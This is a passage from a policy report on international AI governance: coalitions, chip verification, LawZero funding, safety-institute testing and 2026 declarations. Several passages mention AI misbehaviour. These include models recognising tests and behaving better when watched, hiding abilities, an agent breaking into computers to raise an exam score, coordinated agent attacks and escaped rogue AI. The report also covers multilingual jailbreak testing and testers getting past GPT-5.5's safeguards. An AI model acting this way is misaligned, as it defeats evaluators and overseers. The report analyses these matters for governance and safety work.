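The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody will solve AI control in time. Tegmark challenges those who disagree to publish a plan. He doesn't believe any company that says its plan is secret, because even a company that lost the race would be better off if the winner could control its AI. Bengio and colleagues have since published Scientist AI, which is a plan of sorts, though its proof depends on conditions that engineers have yet to meet.

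People can share Tegmark's fears and still want a lead if they dread a permanent dictatorship more. A reader who commented on his essay called this a crucial point of disagreement, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that racing raises the chance of losing control from 10% to 20% but lowers the chance of a lasting worldwide dictatorship from 30% to 10%. Let *d* be how bad the dictatorship would be, where losing control counts as 1. Racing is then the better choice if:

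0.20 + 0.10d < 0.10 + 0.30d

Racing is the better choice when *d* is above 0.5, so someone who considered the dictatorship only two-thirds as bad as losing control would race. If racing instead raised the chance of losing control to 40%, *d* would have to be above 1.5. These probabilities are invented, and I don't expect better estimates to settle the matter, since nobody can measure the real ones.

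Tegmark expects a race to add so much danger that the winner's politics hardly matter, while Amodei expects careful developers to keep control.

Chinese companies would probably pursue powerful AI even without a coalition, so a coalition should be blamed only for how much it speeds them up. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 20 November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If so, export controls may be slowing China now while giving it a reason to stop depending on foreign chips, which would leave the coalition with less influence later. Bessent also called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and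 a Chinese official could use the same reasoning about American models.

Tegmark would have each country set safety standards for its own sake, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. Companies could build as much "tool AI" (controllable AI that helps with specific goals) as they liked, but they could not build AGI until they had quantified its risks, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must. The United States and China would later align their standards and together pressure other countries to adopt them. This might well slow the race, but it requires both governments to conclude that AGI is too dangerous even for them. Countries that had no say in the standards would also have as much reason to resent the two superpowers as they would a coalition of democracies.

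### Acting before everyone agrees

Supporters of a coalition can reply that it could start work now. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects formal treaties to be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. It foresees a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge. Some of these institutions would include every country, while others would include only countries that share values, have the relevant technology or can move faster than the rest.

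Bengio's 2023 plan already pairs a closed network of laboratories with a global body that sets safety standards. China would be outside the laboratories but could help write the standards. Countries can also share safety methods without a political agreement. A test that reveals when a model is hiding its abilities is as useful in Beijing as in Montreal, and Chinese and Western scientists produced the Singapore Consensus without first having to agree on democracy.

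But the Carnegie paper warns that when institutions overlap, governments unhappy with one may turn to another or create a rival, especially when the United States and China are involved. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China had proposed. If it and a democratic coalition each wrote their own definition of a dangerous model, developers could choose the less strict one.

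### What could inspectors count?

Including rivals doesn't guarantee working inspections either. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons, but a decade of work on adding an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Ryan cites this failure as a reason to start designing verification early. It is also a warning that democracies may reject inspections.

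Ryan prefers the example of the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, which he says served rivals as well as friends. They did, but on unequal terms, because the treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, while the United States and the Soviet Union kept theirs. The treaty is good evidence that two rivals can work together to keep a weapon from others, but much weaker evidence that they would let each other inspect their most valuable projects.

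The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a better precedent for that, because it bans the weapons for everyone, and inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their declared stocks. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows from both treaties. Whether such a treaty could work depends on what its inspectors could count.

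| | What a cheat needs | What inspectors could count | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Material by weight, reactors, enrichment plants | A small secret plant |
| Biological weapons | A sample of a germ and ordinary laboratory equipment | Laboratories and some equipment | The purpose of the work |
| Training a frontier model | Many advanced chips and a lot of electricity | Chips, data centres, power use | Small or scattered groups of chips |
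| Running a finished model | A copy of the weights and far fewer chips | Very little | Copies of a file |

The nuclear agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and physics keeps that amount from falling very far. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a treaty limited training runs to 10²⁵ operations, and a cheat had 1,000 hidden H100s working at 40% of full speed, reaching the limit would take:

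10²⁵ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

By October 2025, Epoch AI had identified AI computing clusters in the United States and China with combined computing power equal to about 1.3 million H100s, which was only part of the two countries' total. To be sure that nobody had hidden 1,000 H100s, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of the two countries' computing power. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, 125 hidden chips could do three years later what had first taken 1,000. The treaty would therefore have to keep lowering its limits or stop research that makes training cheaper, which is much harder to track than chips.

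Training a frontier model is therefore currently more like making a nuclear weapon, but it could become more like making a biological weapon as methods improve. A finished model is already closer to a biological weapon, since anyone who has the file can copy it. This supports Ryan's advice to begin early, while counting chips still works.

A coalition could do part of the chip counting without China. The companies that make the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines are based in or near its likely member countries, so it could start with their sales records. It could not count the chips that China makes for itself, or check what China does with the chips it already has.

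### A coalition of rivals

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence before people know how to do it safely. Members would limit the size of training runs. To deal with ever-cheaper training, they would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's AI.

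MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) adds that members would control exports of chips and chipmaking machines, monitor how people make, distribute and use computing power, and use rewards and threats to get others to comply. The halt could last for decades while scientists worked on the problems that made it necessary, much as the Allies planned the postwar financial system at Bretton Woods while they were still fighting.

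MIRI compares its proposal to military coalitions in which enemies joined forces against a greater threat. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together in 480 BC. Venice feared Spanish power and often traded with the Ottomans, but sided with Spain against them in 1571. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran both fought Islamic State in Iraq. MIRI distinguishes these coalitions from NATO, which exists to deter attacks rather than to defeat an enemy already on its way. It doubts that deterrence would work on companies or governments willing to take any risk for the power that superintelligence might give them, so it wants to make superintelligence impossible to build.

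A non-proliferation treaty is meant to keep a dangerous technology from spreading to more people. MIRI's agreement would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from creating it. This gives some extra protection, because anyone who cheated would have to hide years of research as well as the final training run.

The historical examples are encouraging, but MIRI chose coalitions that did form. Britain, France and the Soviet Union failed to agree on an alliance against Germany in the summer of 1939, and the Soviet Union joined Britain's side only after Germany invaded it in 1941. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, waiting for the equivalent of an invasion would be fatal. A government that thinks it can control a superintelligence also has a strong reason to build one in secret, a kind of temptation that Sparta hardly faced in the alliance against Persia.

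MIRI accepts that the threat may not look clear or external, but expects it to become clearer. In the scenario it finds plausible, one of the two governments is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Neither government seemed close to either position in November 2026, when Trump described the technology as "almost completely good". The draft treaty says the political will does not yet exist.

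MIRI's coalition would also conflict with part of Bengio's 2023 plan. He wanted the democracies' laboratories to build defensive AIs smarter than people. MIRI's limits, which would apply to everyone, would prevent this unless the coalition's members agreed that a design such as Scientist AI was safe.

### Who counts as a democracy, and for how long?

If only democracies can join, someone has to decide which countries qualify. Specialists disagree even about very large countries. In 2021 the V-Dem Institute in Sweden classified India as an electoral autocracy, while the Economist Intelligence Unit called it a flawed democracy. Leaving India out would exclude one of the world's biggest markets from the coalition, so members would be tempted to use whichever classification let India in.

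Governments often choose partners for reasons other than democracy. The ten countries that signed the November supply-chain declaration include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and neither is a democracy. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the American official responsible expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. The declaration doesn't claim to create a coalition of democracies, but it suggests that Washington, at least, will accept undemocratic partners that have something useful to offer.

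Members can also stop being democracies. If each of ten members had a 1% chance of doing so in any year, there would be about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) that at least one would do so within twenty years. A coalition would therefore need rules for this from the start. NATO's treaty has no procedure for expelling anyone, and Greece remained a member under a military dictatorship. The European Union can suspend a member's voting rights, but only after all the other governments agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the Union's values, so two offenders can protect each other. A coalition could avoid that problem by letting a large majority suspend a member.

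However, a suspended member would keep everything the others had already shared. It would be safer to limit what any one government could take with it, for example by requiring several members to approve each use of the most powerful systems. Even this would not help much if the suspended member were the United States and most of the computers were on its territory, because the other members, rather than the United States, would lose access to them.

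A coalition could instead judge a country by whether its government lets inspectors in, reports its own incidents promptly, and has courts that can stop it from using shared AI against its citizens. Members would argue about these questions too, but they would have more evidence for answering them than for answering the general question of whether a country is democratic.

### A seat for poorer countries

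Ryan notes that developing countries appear only once in Amodei's essay, as recipients of benefits the coalition might decide to share. Yet many of them are among the most exposed to AI-assisted attacks, because their hospitals have little room for extra patients in an epidemic, their power and water systems often have weak cyberdefences, and some of their economies depend on a few digital platforms. He thinks these countries are unlikely to cooperate with a system that others designed for them.

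Most states have had little say so far. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international work on governing AI. The other states can also have different priorities. Xiong (2026), in *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules*, an opinion piece sympathetic to China's new organisation, says the organisation's founders want the means to build and use AI before they worry about governing frontier systems they do not make.

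China has responded quickly to this with a new intergovernmental organization for AI cooperation. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) says the founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia and Brazil. South Africa also signed, according to Xiong. Brazil and South Africa are democracies that LaForge and Orr wanted in their middle-power market, so a coalition that forced countries to choose between it and China's organization might lose members it needs.

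Ryan would start a UN General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI and give the most exposed countries a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. He would eventually let a body with wider legitimacy than any coalition certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The testing and reporting standards seem more achievable than giving a global body the power to restrict systems, which Washington would almost certainly reject.

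The Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, divides its board equally between developed and developing countries. A coalition could do the same with a fund for AI defences. The fund could also pay for testers and security staff in poorer countries, since a government with nobody to read technical standards gains little from a vote on them. A health ministry that received help securing its hospitals would have a practical reason to report an attack, even if it disliked the coalition's politics.

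### Which jobs need the rivals?

Some tasks become riskier as more governments take part, while others are nearly pointless without China.

| Task | Who has to take part | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Secret research on defensive AI | A few countries that trust one another | Each new member is another place for secrets to leak |
| Sharing software flaws before anyone has fixed them | A few countries at first, then everyone | A hostile government could use them to attack |
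| Requiring safety tests before companies can sell AI | Enough countries to form a valuable market | Companies comply to keep their customers |
| Publishing safety methods and incident reports | Any country that is willing | Readers can check the methods for themselves |
| Preventing retaliation for an attack that nobody ordered | The countries that might retaliate, above all the United States and China | Each has to be able to reach and believe the other |
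| Keeping dangerous open-weight models off the internet | Every country whose developers could publish one | One published copy is enough |
| Limiting training runs or banning superintelligence | Every country able to train such a system | One exception restarts the race |

Chinese companies publish some of the most capable open-weight models, so a ban on dangerous open-weight models would achieve very little if it left China out. But the democracies could start sharing defensive research now, without China's agreement.

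Rivals can sometimes agree on one task while competing on the rest. When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and Bessent said this had nothing to do with their competition for the lead. Xi also wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The agreement on military decisions is hard to verify, because an attack that a person approved can look the same as one that nobody approved.

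Cooperation within a coalition can also make later agreements with rivals harder. If the coalition uses records of chip sales to keep China behind, Chinese officials will have good reason to hide their chips, and inspectors under any future treaty would have to find them.

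## What safety research do governments already fund together?

By late 2026, democratic governments were testing AI models together and sharing the cost of alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI pursue what people actually want. A good test can show how dangerous a model is, and alignment research may make later models safer, but neither would help much against an AI that had already escaped. Bengio wanted highly secure laboratories to research countermeasures for that case, but governments had disclosed almost no joint spending on them, and the programme closest to his plan is one he runs himself.

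### The money for LawZero

On 16 September 2026, at an AI conference in Montréal, Canada and Germany committed up to CAD 300 million to LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025. Before that commitment, LawZero had relied mainly on donors. According to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, LawZero reportedly raised about US$30 million at first and later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation. LawZero (2026) also lists the chip designer Nvidia as a supporter.

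Canada's share is CAD 150 million, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). Germany's is €100 million, which *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben* (Unternehmen-Heute) describes as the other half. But *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* (TVN24) converts €100 million to more than CAD 160 million, which would bring the total to slightly over CAD 300 million. This small discrepancy may only be rounding.

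LawZero plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and build its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. The German digital ministry says its money will support research and development at the new German site. LawZero's announcement lists no other conditions and does not mention who will own the results, which of them LawZero has to publish, what the two governments may use them for, or when they will pay.

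Spending German money in Germany and putting the computers in Canada lets each government point to jobs at home. The European Space Agency similarly awards contracts to each member's companies roughly in proportion to what that member pays. This makes a joint project easier to defend to taxpayers, but it can put people and machines where the money came from instead of where they would be most useful.

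If a Canadian dollar is worth about 73 US cents, the commitment comes to roughly US$220 million, about seven times what LawZero first raised. Divided by the middle-power blueprint's projected cost of a leading training run in 2026, that is:

$220 million ÷ ($480 million × 2.4) ≈ 0.19

The whole commitment would therefore pay for about a fifth of one training run for a leading model. LawZero can start with open-source models instead, but it will need much more money, or help from a large developer, to build a guardrail as capable as the best agents.

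### How much of the 2023 plan is this?

| | Bengio's 2023 network | LawZero in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Several, in several democracies | One organisation, based in Montréal, with a Berlin office planned |
| Funding states | Several, negotiating together | Two, alongside private donors |
| Independence | Non-profit; governments pay but do not run it | Non-profit with an independent board |
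| Secrecy | Defences and advances in capability stay secret | Has published its design and theory; has announced no classified work |
| Umbrella body | Sets safety standards and has a link to the United Nations | None |
| Ban on national advantage | Rules forbid military or economic dominance | None announced |

If LawZero's Berlin office also works on Scientist AI, LawZero's design for an AI without goals, a mistake in the basic idea would affect both sites, so the second would not be an independent safeguard. Starting with one laboratory is reasonable, because dividing CAD 300 million among five would leave each with very little. But if more money becomes available, a laboratory elsewhere with a different method would probably add more protection than a bigger LawZero.

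Having only two government funders also gives each of them more power over LawZero. If one withdrew, LawZero would lose about half its public money, compared with 20% for a laboratory funded equally by five governments. BetaKit reports that LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from "market and government pressures". Its board, chaired by Nike Foundation founder Maria Eitel, can turn down a minister's request, but would struggle to replace CAD 150 million if the government withdrew it in response. Private donors offer some protection, but they have interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to the companies whose models LawZero wants to check.

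LawZero's openness has been useful so far because outside scientists can check its proof for errors. LawZero may have to publish less if hospitals or banks start using its guardrail, since attackers could practise on a published version until they found a way past it.

The nearest thing to an umbrella body is the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada and Germany launched in February 2026 to work with trusted partners on AI. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes its aims as stronger AI capacity, less dependence on foreign technology and shared economic benefit. It does not give the alliance any role in setting safety rules for laboratories. But the two countries signed a declaration the same day that named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, and LawZero had a funding commitment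 seven months later. This suggests that two governments that already agree can act much faster than a treaty conference.

### "On Canadian terms"

The ministers who announced the funding talked a lot about their own countries. Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said it would help ensure that people build the next generation of AI "safely, responsibly, and on Canadian terms". Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, wanted to help Canadian industries "compete and succeed". Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, said the project was strengthening "our technological sovereignty". Bengio said it would improve both countries' sovereignty.

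This does not necessarily conflict with his 2023 ban on using AI for dominance. A country can protect itself from losing access to foreign AI, as America's allies did in June, without making anyone else dependent on it. Canada and Germany also could not dominate the United States or China with a laboratory that can afford only a fifth of a training run.

Helping national industries compete is closer to what the ban was meant to prevent. Suppose Scientist AI proved very good at finding new medicines. The 2023 plan would have LawZero share it with everyone, but a minister who had promised voters a more competitive Canada might want Canadian companies to have it first. The two governments could rule out such early access in their funding agreements, and this would be easier to do before LawZero has anything valuable for them to argue over.

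Ministers may also find it hard to justify the money without pointing to sovereignty and jobs. Other countries would share the protection without paying, so a finance ministry will want to know what its own taxpayers gain. However, Solomon also said that no country could take on such a project alone, according to Unternehmen-Heute.

Thomas Jarzombek, a junior minister in Wildberger's department, made the most direct reference to defence. In rbb's *Bundesdigitalministerium*, he said no European law could stop an American superintelligence that took over the whole internet, and called the LawZero funding a concrete German contribution against the threat from AI. He described LawZero's system as an AI with values and morals that makes sure other AIs follow the rules. He seems to expect something different from what Bengio is trying to build, which is an AI with no goals.

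Canada has put about €1 billion into Cohere, an ordinary AI company, according to *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere*, which summarises reporting by the magazine Der Spiegel. That is more than ten times Canada's commitment to LawZero. Cohere agreed in September to merge with the German company Aleph Alpha. Germany planned to buy a stake in Cohere for a symbolic one euro, in return for guarantees about jobs, research and investment in Germany, and was considering a much larger stake. So governments can get detailed promises from an AI developer, and Canada and Germany could ask LawZero to promise that its work will not serve national advantage.

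### The safety institutes' network

More governments take part in testing. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. The members compare their methods and run joint tests, but the network cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Because Singapore is a member, the network is not strictly a coalition of democracies.

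At the network's launch, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, such as ways to detect fake images. This is one of the few sums tied to the network, and it has little to do with loss of control. Otherwise, members mostly contribute staff time.

Several of these bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as crime and cyberattacks instead of bias or free speech. In June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

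The Trump administration associated AI safety with excessive regulation, so it probably found a name about measurement easier to accept. The new name also describes the network's work more accurately, since members mostly measure what models do. They can still test for loss of control, but governments that have agreed only to improve measurement may find it harder to jointly declare a model too dangerous to release.

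### One exercise, ten languages

In a November 2024 pilot, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore evaluated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages. Singapore then led a much larger exercise on whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. This matters for misuse because someone whose dangerous request fails in English can try it in another language.

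Participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy and intellectual property, as well as prompts designed to get around the models' safeguards. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human reviewers also assessed answers.

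The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. The reliability of the automated judge varied too. That may be the more useful finding, because an institute with no Telugu readers might otherwise trust a score that a Telugu speaker would reject. The participants concluded that translations have to fit the local culture. A question about stealing someone's identity number, for instance, is a poor test in a country where people do not have one. The participants also concluded that testers should check the instructions they give the judge and that human reviewers need clearer guidelines.

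This is a good example of work that countries do better together, since few institutes could find reviewers for all ten languages. But it tested how models answer people's requests, and translating prompts would not reveal whether an agent would break into another company's computers to improve its exam score.

### Testing agents

The network's third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cybersecurity. Participants gave open-weight and closed models tasks from public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. They mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests properly, and they warned against treating the scores as a measure of what the models could do.

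Small differences in method can change an agent's score a great deal. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a simulated network on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Two institutes could correctly report success rates of 20% and 89% for the same agent. A coalition that wanted to restrict models above some level of hacking ability would first have to agree on how many attempts to allow, which tools the agent may use, and for how long. The exercise was useful but modest preparation for such an agreement.

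A serious weakness of public benchmarks is that a model may have seen the problems during training. Tests of one agent on a fixed task would probably also have missed much of what happened in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and took part in the same attack. The institutes would need to let groups of agents run for days in a realistic but closed environment, and the Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it is to keep one closed.

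The United States is the only founding member missing from the published lists of participants in the language and agent exercises. American officials may have followed the work informally, but their government, which has the most influence over frontier developers, was absent from the two largest attempts to agree on methods.

### Sixty small grants

Britain's AI Security Institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control and in line with what people want. It began on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. Canada joined at the start, and the Government of Canada (2025) presented this as an investment in both safer AI and economic growth. Australia's government also became a partner, as did several foundations and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Researchers could apply for £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing power.

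By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute had chosen 60 projects in eight countries for its first grants. Split equally, the whole fund would have given each project £450,000, enough to employ a few researchers for two or three years. The average grant was probably smaller, because the institute planned a second round.

The fund supports 60 projects with many separate approaches, from mathematical theories of how a weak judge can check a stronger AI to studies of what happens inside neural networks. This is closer to the independent lines of research that Bengio wanted in 2023 than LawZero is, and one wrong assumption is unlikely to ruin all the projects. But no project has enough money to build a defensive AI. If one finds a promising method, a government or a company will have to pay to test it on a large model.

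Some of the money comes from the companies whose systems the research is meant to make safer, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI has good reason to want AI that follows instructions, and its contribution does not make the research biased, particularly if the institute chooses the projects. But a fund that depends on developers may be less likely to pay for work showing that the developers' whole approach is unsafe.

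Bengio also sits on the project's expert advisory board. In 2024 he became scientific director of Safeguarded AI, a British programme with aims similar to LawZero's and a planned budget of up to £59 million. His advice is valuable, but governments that rely on the same scientist for several programmes may repeat his mistakes in all of them. They could reduce that risk cheaply by also funding some researchers who disagree with him.

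### A shared reading of the evidence

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Governments agreed to commission it at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, and about 30 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, nominated experts to advise on it. Like the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, it summarises existing research and does not include new experiments.

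The 2026 edition draws on 100 experts and runs to 220 pages, according to Transformer. It covers the whole range of risks from general-purpose AI, including deepfakes, lost jobs, biological weapons and cyberattacks. It makes no specific policy recommendations, so governments with different policies can more easily accept its account of the evidence, but accepting it doesn't commit them to act.

The report warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is studying them, which makes it harder to test them before release. If a model behaves better during tests than afterwards, ten institutes using the same test could reach the same wrong conclusion, and their agreement would make the conclusion look more reliable than it was.

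An annual report also goes out of date quickly. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, and an update followed by October because the field was moving too fast for one report a year. The 2026 edition came out months before the summer's break-ins. A coalition could use the report to agree on which dangers to research, but would need something much faster to decide what to do about a particular model.

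### When Washington said no

Institutes can test an open-weight model without asking anyone, but they need a company's permission to test a closed model before its release. Companies have mostly given this permission voluntarily. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute early access to their models, but the agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Anthropic had already let Britain's institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it that June.

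In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told both companies to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave the British institute no explanation, according to Bloomberg's reporting in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

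Accounts differ on how strong the instruction was. LBC calls it a ban, while Reuters, relying on the Telegraph, calls it a request in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. If it was a request, Anthropic could have refused, but it stopped sharing its models with Britain after two years because its own government asked. If it was an order, Anthropic's willingness to cooperate made no difference. Britain could not insist on seeing the model in either case.

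Washington may have had good reason to check the model's security at home first, since every organisation with early access to a dangerous model is another place it could leak from. But Britain's institute was one of the best places to send it for testing. Its testers had quickly got past GPT-5.5's safeguards, and Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. Keeping such testers out slightly reduces the chance of a leak but raises the chance of missing a fault, perhaps by much more.

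The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the reversal and announced it in a speech the next day. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said people who rely on someone else's technology have to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

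Most other members of the network would probably have had a harder time, since few have as much to offer Washington as Britain does. A coalition could make access more secure by negotiating it for all its members at once, with written terms on how testers protect a model and how quickly Washington has to explain a refusal. Members could also share results, so that if Britain lost access again, it would at least have the findings of any institute that still had access.

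### How much each kind of work receives

Published budgets allow only a rough comparison. Most money for testing comes from national budgets, so the joint exercises depend on what each country spends on its own institute.

| Kind of work | Published money | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | About £66 million a year for Britain's institute | Britain |
| | CAD 50 million over five years for Canada's institute | Canada |
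| | Up to $10 million in 2024 for the American institute | United States |
| Alignment research | Up to CAD 300 million for LawZero | Canada and Germany |
| | £27 million for the Alignment Project | Britain and its partners, including companies |
| Countermeasures | £8.5 million in grants for making society more resistant to AI risks | Britain |
| | No published joint budget for stopping an escaped AI | – |

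The categories overlap. Britain's institute also researches alignment and ways to control AI, so only part of its £66 million goes to testing. LawZero's guardrail could later help defend against attacks too. But LawZero's commitment is about six times the size of the Alignment Project, which makes alignment research the best-funded joint activity.

Even national figures can be hard to find. *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, an article by the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that the research organisation Agora Digitale Transformation tried to work out what Germany spends on AI. The organisation found just over €800 million in budget lines with a clear link to AI in the 2026 core budget, but could attribute only about €125 million unambiguously to AI. Germany's commitment to LawZero is almost as large as that €125 million, though Germany may not pay it all in one year. If parliament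 cannot tell how much the government spends on AI, it will have even more trouble finding out how much goes to safety.

These figures would not include secret programmes, and countermeasures are the work governments are most likely to keep secret. Cybersecurity agencies also do a great deal that would help against a rogue AI, but their budgets rarely separate it from protection against human hackers. For example, Narayan said in his October speech that two British government pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. He also announced a task force to protect the government from rogue attacks.

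Some evidence suggests that the gap in countermeasures is real. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assesses how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI by the end of August 2026. Most had set up suitable institutions but were weaker at technical testing and at checking whether companies complied. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Emergency response and cross-border exercises were among the clearest gaps. The assessment may miss some preparations because it relies on public information and leaves out military uses of AI, though any emergency plan that hospitals or power companies are meant to follow would have to be shared with them.

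## How have governments responded?

Governments have been more willing to sign declarations about dangerous AI than to pay for defences against it. Between 21 September and 15 November 2026, 28 governments signed at least one joint text on AI safety or security. None of these texts sets up a shared laboratory or obliges signatories to help a country under attack by a rogue AI. Most of the commitments concern testing models, reporting incidents and protecting supply chains, and they depend largely on the signatories' goodwill.

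### A British proposal from 2023

In August 2023, soon after Bengio's first Senate testimony, the British House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee suggested something a little like his coalition. Its interim report, *The Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out twelve challenges, including the possibility that AI threatens human life. The committee supported a global summit on AI safety. It also wanted a separate forum in which countries with liberal, democratic values could protect one another against states and other groups that would use AI against them. The forum proposal covered deliberate misuse but not loss of control.

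Such committees can only advise ministers. Britain included China in the summit that November, and China signed a general declaration that mentioned both misuse and unintended problems of control. The next day a smaller group of friendly governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models. The two agreements were much what the committee had wanted, but the smaller group did not plan a common defence.

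### Twenty-two leaders and three requests

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the first of the 2026 declarations on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before deployment, and give qualified outsiders enough access to judge the risks.
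2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

The leaders mention the summer's break-ins and insist that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish president's announcement, gives the official count as 22 leaders from 20 countries. Some news reports give other totals because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission.

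The first request is for companies to carry out "mandatory" testing, but only governments can make testing mandatory for a company's competitors. The 20 governments that signed could each have promised to pass a law requiring it at home.

The proposed institution is the most ambitious part of the Call. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The nuclear agency's inspectors have treaty rights of access, whereas the Call only asks states to explore the idea of an institution. The Hindustan Times points out that the Call creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

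Governments would also be slow to act once a model crossed a threshold. Suppose the institution had chosen as its threshold the ability to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, which GPT-5.5 showed in British tests earlier in 2026. Governments would have had to agree that the test was sound, arrange a meeting and decide what to do about a model that customers were already using. They might have written better rules for the next model, but a meeting of foreign ministers can't stop an attack that spreads within hours.

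The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. The signatories' countries build very few of the leading models, so the signatories were mostly asking companies in other countries to change.

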